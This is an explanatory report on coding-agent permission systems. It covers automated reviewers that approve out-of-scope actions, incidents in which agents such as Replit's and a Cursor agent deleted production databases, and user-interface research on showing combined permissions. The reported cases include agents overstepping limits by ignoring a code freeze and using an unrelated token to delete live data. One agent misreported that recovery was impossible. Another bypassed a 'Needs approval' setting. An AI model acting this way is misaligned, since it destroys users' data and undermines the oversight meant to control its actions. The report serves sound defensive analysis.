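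In these runs, the reviewers approved 54 percent of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 93 percent in Codex and 80 percent in Qwen Code. Yang and colleagues then resubmitted the recorded actions, first with the original request and then with a sentence stating the limits.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | With limits stated | Authorised actions blocked: original request | With limits stated |
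|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% of 24 | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% of 84 | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% of 35 | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The reviewers' answers can change when a review is repeated, which is why Claude Code's rate for the original requests rose from 54 to 67 percent on the same 24 actions.

Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a limit that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Stronger models didn't reliably help. Codex's reviewer approved 77 of the 84 actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. Stating the limits didn't remove every error either. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk, and approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible.

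The tasks come from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier stress test of auto mode that used deliberately ambiguous requests, so the high miss rates don't describe ordinary use. Yang and colleagues report that most out-of-scope actions in that test received approval and that many actions that changed something never reached the reviewer. The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were more complete than what most users would write.

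These results don't contradict the 89 percent in Anthropic's tester study, because the planted commands there were clearly dangerous. A reviewer can be good at recognising danger but poor at guessing an unstated limit, since deleting a colleague's old files looks the same as deleting one's own. Anthropic found a related weakness in an early test, where the reviewer missed 17 percent of 52 real overeager actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might take a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission for a force push.

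A user at a prompt has an advantage because they know whose files the agent was supposed to delete. Yang and colleagues didn't test people, so it is unknown whether users would notice the wrong owner in a command, particularly after 50 earlier prompts. Stating the limits in the request helped the agents as well as the automated reviewers. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks this way, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

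## Incidents in which an agent held more authority than intended

In at least five publicly documented incidents between July 2025 and July 2026, an agent deleted or disrupted a live system with no attacker involved. The agent's access usually came from several separate decisions, such as storing a login token for one job and letting the agent read project files for another. The main accounts, which sometimes conflict, come from people who lost data and from companies whose products were involved.

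### Instructions and enforced permissions

Reports of these accidents often confuse failures of instructions with failures of enforced permissions. An instruction, such as a line in a project's guidance file or a message announcing a code freeze (a period when nobody may change the software), influences only what the model attempts. An enforced permission, such as a deny rule or a read-only database account, stops a forbidden action even if the model attempts it.

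A model failure occurs when a model ignores an instruction, regardless of how much access it has. A settings failure occurs when the enforced limits allow something their owner thought they would prevent. Many accidents involve both, because the model must attempt the action and the settings must allow it. Approval prompts and automated reviewers combine enforcement with judgment, because the program holds the action back until a person or a second model decides whether to allow it.

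### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, an online programming service. After nine days, according to SaaStr, the agent deleted a live production database containing 1,206 executive records and about 1,200 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meant to stop all changes, but it was only an instruction.

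SaaStr's biggest complaint was that the agent had direct access to production data during development sessions. An agent that builds an application has to be able to change a database, which is harmless if the database contains only test data. In this incident, the same access extended to live records.

Replit also had a rollback function for undoing changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent told Lemkin a rollback wouldn't work in this case, but that he recovered the data manually. SaaStr accuses the agent of trying to conceal the deletion and falsely claiming that recovery was impossible. Fortune also raises the possibility that the agent didn't know about the recovery options. Either way, the agent was wrong about the damage, so its explanation that it had "panicked" isn't good evidence of why it deleted the data.

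Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never have been possible. The company began separating development and production databases automatically, which Masad said would prevent such deletions "categorically", according to Tom's Hardware. It also improved rollback and was developing a planning-only mode, in which users could discuss changes with the agent without risking live code. That mode would enforce the kind of restriction Lemkin had tried to impose by declaring a freeze.

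Replit now says in its documentation that the agent can't modify the production database. But when a user publishes the application, Replit applies any structural changes the agent made in the development database, including deleted tables and columns, to the production database. The agent's work can therefore still affect live data, but only after the user decides to publish.

### The PocketOS token

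PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Crane, describes what happened next. The agent ran into a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It found a login token in an unrelated file and used it to send one request, which deleted the production database in nine seconds.

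Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he didn't know it could also delete storage. Several other protections were weaker than they looked.

| Control | What it was meant to do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Staging environment | Keep test work away from live data | The token also worked on production |
| Domain token | Add and remove web domains | It gave access to everything in the account |
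| Written rules for the agent | Prevent destructive actions nobody had requested | The agent didn't follow them, and nothing enforced them |
| 48-hour delay on deletions | Give users time to undo a mistake | It covered Railway's dashboard but not direct requests from programs |
| Backups | Allow recovery after a loss | The deletion removed the recent ones from Crane's view |

Most of these arrangements had a sensible purpose. Coding agents routinely read project files and send requests to online services. According to Railway's account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*), the company carried out authenticated requests immediately because customers' automated scripts relied on that. Like Hardy's compiler, the agent used authority granted for a different purpose.

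The deletion happened on a Friday. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day reconstructing newer reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab says the company has all its data back.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could limit a token's access. Crane writes that Railway's tokens had no limits by operation, environment or resource, so every token had full control. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to a single workspace, project or environment. He concedes that this choice wasn't obvious when creating a token and that the easiest path gave the token more access than it needed.

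Both may be partly right. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists are limited in where they work, and he doesn't mention one that could change domains but not delete storage. A token limited to staging would have protected the production database. But if Crane needed to manage the live service's domains, even the narrowest suitable token might have been able to delete that service's storage.

They also disagree about the backups. Crane, citing Railway's documentation, says Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so one deletion removed both. Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site and that the deletion made the backups look unavailable. The recovery supports Railway's claim that a copy survived. But after 30 hours Crane still had no answer about whether recovery was possible, and he couldn't use the backup to help his customers during that time.

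Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions that programs request and to the deletion of backups. The delay makes a mistaken deletion reversible but doesn't reduce what a token can do. According to Tom's Hardware, Railway also promised to reconsider how it presents token permissions.

In its "confession", the most widely quoted part of the story, the agent listed the rules it had broken. One of those rules prohibited destructive git commands unless the user asked for them, and deleting a storage volume isn't a git command. The agent reasonably concluded afterwards that the rule's purpose covered the deletion, but a program enforcing the rule as written would have allowed it. Crane concluded that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing".

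Crane also criticises Cursor for advertising guardrails against destructive actions. He doesn't say which of Cursor's approval settings were on, so it is unclear whether one of them failed or had been set to allow the request.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

On 26 February 2026, Claude Code deleted the live course platform of DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering. The platform held two and a half years of students' homework and projects. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* is an unusually detailed account by Grigorev, who founded the organisation and was supervising the agent at the time.

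The deletion involved Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform keeps a record, called the state file, of the resources it manages. Grigorev was moving a second website to Amazon's cloud, and the accident followed from a series of decisions:

1. He added the new site to the Terraform setup that already managed the course platform. Claude advised him to keep them separate, but sharing saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month.
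2. He let Claude run Terraform on a new computer that didn't have the state file. Terraform therefore treated the existing platform as missing and began creating a duplicate. He noticed and stopped it.
3. He asked Claude to find and delete the duplicates.
4. He copied the old state file to the new computer in an archive. Claude unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file, which he didn't notice.
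5. Claude proposed using Terraform's `destroy` command because it would be "cleaner and simpler". The proposal sounded logical to him, so he let it continue.

The command deleted the platform's database, network and servers because it ran with the old state file. With the newer one, it would probably have deleted only the duplicates. The command and credentials were the same in both cases, so a permission rule that matches the command's name couldn't have distinguished between them. The state file determined what the agent could destroy, but no permission setting referred to it.

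Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains why there were duplicates to clean up. The deletion of the platform became possible when the old, more complete state file came back, and was not caused by the file being missing earlier.

Terraform normally lets a person check a plan before anything changes, but Grigorev had left that check to the agent. His timeline also describes the destructive command as auto-approved, which means Terraform didn't ask for confirmation. He was counting on the nightly backups, but they disappeared along with the database. Amazon's support staff found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it after 24 hours. To reach them, he bought a faster support plan, which adds about 10 percent to his cloud bill.

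In this case, the agent didn't ignore an order. It announced the command before running it, and it had earlier recommended a setup that would have kept the two projects separate. Grigorev writes that the incident was his fault. Inexperience doesn't explain it, because he teaches Terraform in his own courses, as Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* notes.

He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands or write Terraform files. He reads each plan and runs the commands himself. He also moved the state file to shared storage, created backups that Terraform doesn't control, and turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and Amazon's cloud. A program with his credentials can still turn that protection off, as he acknowledges, but a single mistaken command can no longer delete everything. Every night, an automated job restores the latest backup and checks that the database works.

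### A live database in a field for disposable ones

A smaller accident in July 2026 involved Prisma, a tool for changing the structure of a database. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records that a developer gave a Claude Opus 5 agent access to a personal project's production database and let it repair the database's structure on its own. The agent ran a Prisma command that compares two versions of a structure, and Prisma deleted all 22 tables.

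To make such comparisons, older versions of Prisma used a "shadow database", a disposable copy in which they replayed earlier changes. Prisma wiped this copy at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that Prisma usually created the shadow database itself, but many hosting services didn't allow this, so their users had to supply the address of one. In this case the agent supplied the address of the production database.

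The developer had knowingly given the agent access to live data, but presumably didn't intend for a planning step to erase everything. Someone approving commands by name might well have allowed this one, since comparing two structures sounds harmless. Prisma's documentation warned users not to enter the same address in both places, but the program didn't enforce the warning. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

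Prisma 8 has no shadow database and no command for resetting a database. It calculates changes by comparing two descriptions of the database structure, without connecting to any database. Madden argues that accidents like this are failures of the tools and that stronger warnings won't help, because agents often override warnings that block their goal. Prisma is promoting its new version, so it has a reason to emphasise faults that the new version fixes. But the argument fits this case well, because without a disposable shadow database, an agent can't confuse one with a real database.

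Madden admits that no tool can stop a program that holds the database's credentials from connecting directly and doing anything those credentials allow. For databases it hosts, Prisma plans to address this with a service that makes the changes remotely, so that neither the developer nor the agent needs permission to modify the production database.

### The AWS disruption and Kiro

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's own AI tools had contributed to at least two AWS outages the previous December. In the more serious one, engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The resulting interruption lasted 13 hours, according to Reuters' summary in The Standard, which attributes the Financial Times' account to people familiar with the matter.

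In a published rebuttal, Amazon confirmed a disruption but blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the disruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had enquired about it. According to The Decoder, Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

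The two accounts of the main event can be reconciled. Kiro decided to delete the environment, and the access controls allowed the deletion to succeed. Amazon doesn't deny Kiro's choice, but argues that the same role could have caused the same trouble with any tool or with a person typing commands. That is true of the permission, but it doesn't settle whether an engineer working by hand would have chosen to delete a running system.

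Amazon had a reason to blame the settings rather than the agent, because it sells Kiro and, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, had set a goal for 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding each week. But admitting to misconfigured access controls also reflects badly on a cloud company, which makes that part of the explanation more believable. The Financial Times' sources were anonymous, and neither the newspaper nor Amazon has published the role's permissions or a log of the agent's actions.

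Amazon called the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". In comments quoted by The Decoder, it said more narrowly that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". An internal incident would be consistent with the narrower statement, but too few details are public to judge what happened.

Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, among other safeguards. GeekWire described the dispute as being about who or what is responsible when an agent's action goes wrong. The new requirement addresses the access problem whatever the answer, because a second person must now agree before anyone's tool can reach a live system.

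### Separating the model's failures from the settings' failures

Obeying the available instructions would have prevented some of these accidents but not others.

| Accident | Instruction or warning | Access that made it possible | Would obedience have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | A code freeze | Development sessions could change live data | Yes |
| PocketOS | Rules against destructive actions | A token for the whole account | Probably, if the agent had applied the rules' purpose |
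| DataTalks.Club | No known instruction against the command | One Terraform setup for two projects | No |
| The Prisma project | A warning in the documentation | Write access to the live database | Yes, if the agent had seen the warning |
| AWS Cost Explorer | None made public | A misconfigured role | Unknown |

Tighter enforced limits would probably have prevented the Replit and PocketOS accidents even if the model had behaved just as badly. According to Amazon, the same is true of the AWS disruption. In the DataTalks.Club case, Claude had recommended keeping the two setups separate. Doing so, and giving each its own credentials, would have confined the damage to the new website.

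The Prisma case is harder because the developer wanted the agent to repair the live database. A read-only credential would have protected the data but prevented the repair. When a task needs dangerous access, the remaining options are to make the tool's operations safer, have someone check each change, or make changes reversible. Railway's 48-hour delay is an example of the last option, and it works even when everyone misjudges the action.

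These accidents usually require both an agent that attempts a destructive action and a token that permits it. Some companies blame only the model or only the user, which leaves out one of these conditions. Improving the model might make such attempts rarer, but a misplaced token would still permit the same actions. Narrowing the token's permissions limits only what an agent can do with that token, and an agent willing to delete things to get past an obstacle may find another credential that works.

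### The billing-role near miss

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a near miss of its own, in which Claude tried to grant excessive authority rather than use it destructively. Someone had asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, but Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control over the account. The automated reviewer in auto mode blocked the action because the role didn't match the request.

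If the action had gone through, whoever received the role could have changed or deleted almost anything in the account, perhaps while believing they could only view bills. This would have resembled the case of Crane's token, whose owner didn't know it could do more than its intended task. Such a grant can also go unnoticed for months, because a role that is too broad still does its intended job.

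The request stated its limit clearly, which probably helped, as it did in Yang and colleagues' experiments. The reviewer only had to compare "read-only billing" with "full administrative control".

Anthropic doesn't say whether the cloud service would have accepted the change. If the agent's credentials allowed it to assign an administrator role, the reviewer was the last safeguard, and the settings had already given the agent far more authority than a billing task needed. If they didn't, the service would have refused the change even if the reviewer had approved it. This matters because the reviewer makes mistakes, so it is a less reliable limit than credentials that can't assign the role.

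Anthropic described two other blocked actions from its internal use. In one, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In the other, Claude tried to stop processes on about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Anthropic says that in all three cases, Claude found a safer approach or consulted the user. The company chose these examples to promote auto mode, so they show that the reviewer can catch serious mistakes but not how often it does.

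### Mechanisms and rates

A single well-documented accident can prove that a combination of permissions is dangerous. The PocketOS incident is a good example because PocketOS and its cloud provider, Railway, agree that the token had access to the whole account and that the deletion took effect immediately, though they disagree about much else. Railway then changed how deletions work, which is further evidence that the problem was real. Statements against the speaker's interest, such as Grigorev's acceptance of blame, are also more convincing than complaints about another company.

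Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Calculating how often this happens would also require the number of comparable sessions in which nothing went wrong. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if there had been one million sessions, but about one in 530,000 if there had been 100 million. Cyera sells software for controlling agents, so it has a commercial reason to look for cases.

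The number of cases is uncertain. People are more likely to report a deleted database than an excessive permission that did no harm, several of the best-known accounts come from founders with an audience, and companies may keep their own accidents private. A collection of incidents can also mix different causes. For example, SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* concerns folder entries that lead to another location, and the deletion may have little to do with how anyone combined permissions.

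The AI Incident Database dates the Prisma accident to 28 July 2026, but one of the three reports it collects places it in early August, so someone counting carelessly could include it twice. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Madden's article about the problem appeared on 30 July and mentions what seems to be the same case.

Some reported agent accidents may not involve an agent. In October 2026, the newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second series of the Swedish reality show *The Challenge Sverige* from a production company's server. The story spread through articles such as Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, which included a denial from the broadcaster, TV4. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 investigated and found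 that human error caused the deletion and no AI was involved. A backup had also failed, so the editors had to cut the series again from the raw footage.

The case is also a reminder that people delete important data without an agent's help. Researchers would need to compare similar work done with and without agents, under similar permissions, to find out whether agents make such accidents more likely. The Decoder reports that Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but Amazon's rebuttal contains no figures to check this against.

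## How products show users an agent's combined permissions

Crane, whose company lost its database to an agent, didn't know that the token he had created for managing web domains could also delete storage. The settings screens of agent tools can leave users similarly unaware, because they mostly display the rules people wrote, not everything those rules together allow the agent to do. Researchers tested whether displaying the combined permissions helps users of an older system, Windows file permissions.

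### Experiments with Windows file permissions

A Windows administrator controls access to files with rules that allow or deny a person or a group. Windows XP displayed these rules as a list. Reeder, Bauer and colleagues objected in *Expandable grids for visualizing and authoring computer security policies* (2008) that people could see each rule only in isolation, not how the rules interact. *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2009) cites a 2005 study by Maxion and Reeder as evidence that people struggle to detect and resolve conflicts between rules. Windows could also display the combined result, but that screen was three clicks away, and many people assumed they had finished a task when they hadn't.

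Reeder and colleagues designed an alternative, the Expandable Grid, which lists people and groups along the top and files and folders down the side. The colour of each square shows whether that person can use that file once the computer has combined all the rules. Clicking a square is supposed to change the permission.

The 2008 experiment compared the grid with the Windows list. *Visualization* (Endert, 2009) reports that the participants were 36 engineering undergraduates with no system administration experience, and that their tasks included viewing permissions, changing them and resolving conflicts. *Why Usability Can't Be Just Skin Deep* (Bauer, 2009) gives their accuracy on nine kinds of task, each in a small and a large version. Participants were more accurate with the grid in 13 of the 18 comparisons, less accurate in three and equally accurate in two. Accuracy averaged about 84 percent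 with the grid and 57 percent with the list, and the widest gap was 100 percent against 6 percent.

However, the grid also used a new method for resolving conflicts, in which the most recent rule took precedence. As Bauer points out, the improvement could have come from the display, the new method or both.

The 2009 follow-up tested the effect of the grid separately from that of the method for resolving conflicting rules. Its 54 participants, all students in technical subjects, played a teaching assistant managing a music department's files. One group of 18 used the Windows list. Another used the grid with Windows' own method, and the last used the grid with a method that favours the more specific rule wherever possible. Under Windows' method, a denial takes precedence when conflicting rules differ in whom they cover, and the narrower rule takes precedence when they differ in which file or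 folder they cover.

| Task | Windows list | Grid, Windows method | Grid, specific rule wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles keeps his access after joining a group that lacks it | 0 of 18 | 1 | 10 |
| Kent loses his access after a demotion | 14 of 18 | 16 | 9 |
| Lance loses access to everything in a folder | 0 of 18 | 7 | 17 |
| Adria gets the same access as her colleagues | 7 of 18 | 15 | 11 |
| Jana gets access that one of her groups lacks | 8 of 18 | 2 | 16 |
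| Pablo gets access that one of his groups lacks | 7 of 18 | 4 | 13 |
| All six tasks | 33.3% | 41.7% | 70.4% |

Replacing the list with the grid while keeping the Windows method raised accuracy by only about 8 percentage points, and Reeder and colleagues report no significance test for that difference. Changing the method added almost 29 points. *More than skin deep* (2011), the published version of the study, reports that the choice of method made a statistically significant difference in five of the six tasks.

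The display's average effect was small because it helped a lot in some tasks and did harm in others. Lance's task most resembles unintended authority in an agent tool. Participants had to remove him from the 2008 group of head assistants and make sure he couldn't open anything in an "Admin" folder. A rule already denied him access to the folder. But he also belonged to the 2007 group, which could read the gradebook inside it, and the 2008 group's denial had been masking that permission. Removing him from the 2008 group therefore opened the gradebook to him. Nobody who used the list completed the task, while 7 of the 18 people who used the grid under the same rules did.

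In Jana's task, the grid made things worse. Jana belonged to one group that had access to a file and another that was denied access. When a participant clicked her red square, the computer added a rule allowing her access, but the group's denial overrode it and the square stayed red. The grid showed the correct result but not which rule caused it. A Claude Code user who denies `Bash(aws *)` and then allows one listing command would have the same difficulty with a screen that displayed only "blocked", because they would also need to know which rule to change.

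Letting specific rules win can leave access in place by mistake. In one of the study's tasks, Kent had personal permission to read and change grades, and he kept it after joining a student group that was denied access. Half the participants failed this task, though the method was the easiest to use overall. With an agent, this kind of mistake is probably more serious than blocking too much, so the study doesn't mean that Claude Code should let narrow allow rules override deny rules.

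Reeder and colleagues balanced the tasks so that neither method had an advantage, but they had no data on how often each kind of task arises at work. Participants finished within minutes, so nobody had to remember why they had written a rule months earlier. The imaginary file server had about 500 people and groups and 500 files and folders, which fit in a grid. A coding agent can propose an unlimited number of commands, so a display would have to group them into broader categories.

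### Michael and Roesner's review of agent permissions

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions. It compares how the systems let users state a policy, turn it into internal rules and enforce those rules. Twelve systems reduce the work of writing rules, for example by accepting ordinary language or predicting the rules from the user's request. Eleven define their rules formally, and twelve enforce them without relying on a model's judgement. No system does all three, and only six clearly let users change or revoke permissions later.

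They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork (a desktop agent), ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and Codex. For each, they created a new account and explored the menus. Where the product offered permissions, they granted a few, such as access to a test Gmail account or a folder, and gave the agent tasks under each available setting. Finally, they revoked the permissions and checked whether the agent had lost them.

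The products tended either to ask the user often or to leave the decision to an automatic process that the user could barely see or control. ChatGPT's chat mode asked before every action covered by a permission, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail freely. A user who had seen the prompts in chat mode could easily have expected them in agent mode too.

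The Claude chatbot let users set each action to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". It sometimes created an email draft without asking, even when the user had selected "Needs approval" for that action. The call was marked in the browser's log as needing no approval, and Claude explained that it had inferred permission from the request. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. A draft does little harm, but users would expect a prompt from the setting's name, and the only stricter option was to block the action.

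In Claude Cowork, a new session started without the folder permissions granted in earlier ones, but reopening an old session from the app's history restored its permissions. Michael and Roesner found no way to revoke them permanently within the app, so a user looking at a new session would underestimate what the app could still do. Codex was clearer because its automatic review had a separate setting and was off by default, although that setting applied to every tool in the session.

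Hidden checks can also make a product stricter than its settings suggest. ChatGPT refused to send a harmless email that resembled a prompt injection, citing OpenAI's safety checks. According to Michael and Roesner, Zhang and Wang surveyed 18 web agents and found a related mismatch, in which the permission that takes effect is broader than the one the user chose during an interaction.

A walkthrough like this can show that a setting's label doesn't match the product's behaviour, but not how many users the label misleads. The researchers used new accounts with few permissions, so they would have missed problems that appear only after months of saved approvals. They also couldn't inspect the products' code. They concluded that a model had approved the email draft, but a fixed rule exempting drafts could have produced the same log entry, and Claude's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence.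 The products may also have changed since June.

Claude Code wasn't among the five. In its auto mode, written rules decide some calls first, and most edits in the working directory go ahead without review. Michael and Roesner mention this mode only briefly, and their statement that a model decides approvals for "all actions" is too broad.

### What Claude Code and Codex display

Claude Code's `/permissions` screen lists every permission rule and the settings file it comes from. Users can open it while the agent is working, and changes take effect from the next tool call. When auto mode is available, another tab shows the automated reviewer's rules. Listing the source files helps users delete forgotten approvals, but the screen is still a list of rules and has the weakness that Reeder and colleagues identified. A user who sees `Bash` among the ask rules still has to know that most commands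 won't cause a prompt when the sandbox is on.

The trust dialog appears before a project's settings can widen what the agent may do. It lists the allow rules and extra directories that the folder would grant. According to Anthropic, when a user moves a running session to an untrusted folder, the dialog also lists the hooks and helper commands that the folder's settings would activate. Before version 2.1.246, the dialog didn't list them in this case. The dialog doesn't show what these additions would allow in combination with the user's existing rules. It appears only in interactive sessions, so nobody sees it when a script starts Claude Code.

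Claude Code warns users about some rule mistakes at startup. If a deny or ask rule names a tool that doesn't exist, it warns that the rule may contain a typo. A misspelled allow rule soon causes unwanted prompts, but without a warning, a misspelled deny rule can go unnoticed until the agent does what the rule was supposed to prevent. This check covers only tool names, so it can't catch `Write(docs/**)`, which names a real tool but never blocks a write. Claude Code also warns about allow rules such as `Bash(git * main)`, where the star stands for the part of the command that determines what Git does.

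The `/sandbox` panel comes closer to displaying a combined result. Its Config tab shows the resolved sandbox settings, the values that apply after Claude Code combines their sources, so users don't have to merge several files by hand. However, the tab covers only shell commands.

Anthropic also suggests testing the sandbox by asking Claude to run a few harmless commands, such as one that tries to create a file in the home directory. Commands that a user types at Claude Code's own shell prompt normally run outside the sandbox and so don't test it.

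When a command needs approval to run outside the sandbox, the prompt is titled "Bash command (unsandboxed)". The user won't see this prompt if an allow rule, such as the "python" rule, has already approved a retry outside the sandbox. Anthropic documents an ask rule, `Bash(dangerouslyDisableSandbox:true)`, that restores the prompt for these retries even when an allow rule matches.

In Codex, the `/status` command shows which directories belong to the workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. This is useful because the workspace includes more than the project folder. Users can also run any command under the sandbox with Codex's `sandbox` command to see what happens. On macOS, it can log what the sandbox blocked, and users can choose which permission profile to test. But this tests only the sandbox. If a command rule allows the same command, Codex would run it outside the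 sandbox in a real session, and the outcome could be quite different.

| Display | What the user sees | Separate settings or combined result? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, `/permissions` | All rules and their source files | Separate |
| Claude Code, trust dialog | What a folder's settings would add | Separate |
| Claude Code, startup warnings | Certain faulty rules | Separate |
| Claude Code, `/sandbox` Config tab | Resolved sandbox settings | Combined, for shell commands in the sandbox |
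| Codex, `/status` | Directories in the workspace | Combined, for the workspace's directories |
| Codex, `sandbox` command | What happens to one command | Combined, for the sandbox only |

None of these displays covers the rules, the permission mode, the sandbox and the credentials together, so none shows the agent's effective permissions.

### A summary of what runs without asking

The Expandable Grid suggests one improvement, which is to display outcomes. For an agent tool, this could be a short summary of what runs without a prompt. Suppose a developer uses Claude Code in Manual mode with the sandbox's default settings and the rule `Bash(python:*)`. A summary based on the documented behaviour might look like this:

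| Action | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Most shell commands inside the sandbox | Run without asking |
| A Python command that fails inside the sandbox | May run again outside it, without asking |
| An edit to a project file by the editing tool | You decide |
| An edit to a project file by a sandboxed command | Usually runs without asking |
| A sandboxed command connecting to a new host | You decide |
| A sandboxed command reading most files on this computer, including credentials | Usually runs without asking |

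The second row would surprise someone who had read only the settings file, and the difference between the third and fourth rows might too. Solver-based analysis could help produce such a table for fixed rules, as it already does for AWS's cloud policies.

An inaccurate summary could be worse than none, because people would stop checking the rules themselves. Developers would have to update the summary whenever the product changed, or it could become wrong, as Red Hat's scanner did when it gave wrong results for `find` rules after Anthropic had changed what those rules permit. The summary would also have to change when the user switched modes, since Claude Code sets aside the "python" rule in auto mode.

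A six-row summary also leaves out exceptions, but a complete one might be as hard to read as the settings file. Credentials would probably take up the most space. The summary could state that the agent can read a cloud key, but the tool would have to query the cloud service to find out what the key can do.

### Explaining why an action ran

Jana's task suggests that people also need to know which setting produced a result. Reeder and colleagues (2009) describe Know, an earlier system by Kapadia and others that explains why access was refused and how the person might get it. Claude Code does a little of this when a rule prevents it from reading a page on Anthropic's own site, because the refusal message names the rule.

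Approvals need an explanation even more than denials do, because a user at least notices when something fails. For a Python command that ran outside the sandbox, a trace could record that no hook, deny rule or ask rule applied, that the rule `Bash(python:*)` in a particular file approved it, and that the command was retried after failing inside the sandbox. The user could then remove the rule or turn off retries.

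Such a trace has to come from the program that made the decision. When Michael and Roesner asked Claude why it had created a draft without approval, Claude answered with its own interpretation, which may not match what the software did. A trace also comes too late to prevent damage such as the PocketOS deletion.

An agent that receives a detailed explanation of every refusal may use it to look for another way to complete the same action. To reduce this risk, a tool could show the full trace to the user and give the model only a brief refusal, though a helpful agent would then have more trouble finding an acceptable alternative.

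### Previewing a new rule

Claude Code's permission prompts give a limited preview of what a saved rule will allow. In Anthropic's example, the prompt for `npm test` offers not to ask again for `npm test *`, so the user can see that the rule will also cover the same command with extra arguments. If the prompt can't show everything a lasting approval would allow, Claude Code offers only a one-time approval.

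This preview shows the pattern but leaves out some of its consequences, such as that an allow rule can also approve a retry outside the sandbox. A fuller preview might add the line "This also lets matching commands run outside the sandbox". Tools that compare two versions of a policy, such as Margrave, could find some of these consequences automatically.

In another approach, the user states the access decision they want and the system proposes rules that would produce it. Reeder and colleagues describe one such design, Cao and Iverson's Intentional Access Management. A developer could ask for "no prompts when running the test script", and the tool might propose a rule for that script instead of one for all of Python. The developer would still have to choose among the proposals, and an agent's open-ended task may not have a result anyone can specify beforehand.

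Extra text in a prompt also gives users more to read. People already approve most prompts, and Michael and Roesner warn that frequent requests encourage users to ignore warnings and grant too much. A preview would probably work better if it appeared only when a new rule allowed more than the command the user was approving. Even then, the rule's effects might change later if the user turned on the sandbox or changed modes.

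### Warning when settings cancel each other

A tool could alert users when one setting makes another ineffective. When someone turns on Claude Code's sandbox with a general `Bash` ask rule in place, the tool could warn them that most of the prompts will stop. Codex could point out the old `sandbox_mode` line that makes it ignore a newer permission profile. Reeder and colleagues mention a precedent, Al-Shaer and Hamed's Firewall Policy Advisor, which detects conflicts between firewall rules.

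Many conflicts are intentional, however. A broad deny rule and a narrower allow rule may come from two people who both know that the denial wins. If the tool warned about every overlap, users would learn to dismiss the warnings, including the few that mattered. Some access-control systems go further and treat any conflict as an error. That makes the result easy to predict, but it would be a nuisance in agent tools, where rules come from users, projects and administrators, and the people writing them don't see all the others.

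A narrower warning would cover only restrictions that have stopped working, such as the ask rule that the sandbox suppresses and the profile that Codex ignores. It would leave out an allow rule that a deny rule overrides, since that combination only blocks more than someone wanted. It would also miss permissions that don't conflict but are dangerous together, such as read access to a credential and access to the service that accepts it. Red Hat tried to find such pairs automatically but got only false alarms.

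### Presets

Presets reduce the number of combinations users have to understand. When Codex starts, it checks whether the folder is under version control, which records changes to files. If so, it recommends letting the agent edit the workspace but having it ask before going further. Otherwise, it recommends read-only access. This makes sense because version control often lets a developer undo a bad edit. Depending on the setup, Codex may also stay read-only until the user trusts the folder.

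Anthropic publishes starter presets for common situations and recommends adjusting them. Each adjustment makes a preset's name less informative. Someone who starts with a cautious preset and saves ten approvals may still think of it as cautious. A tool could show a list of changes from the original preset, which would be much shorter than the full list of rules.

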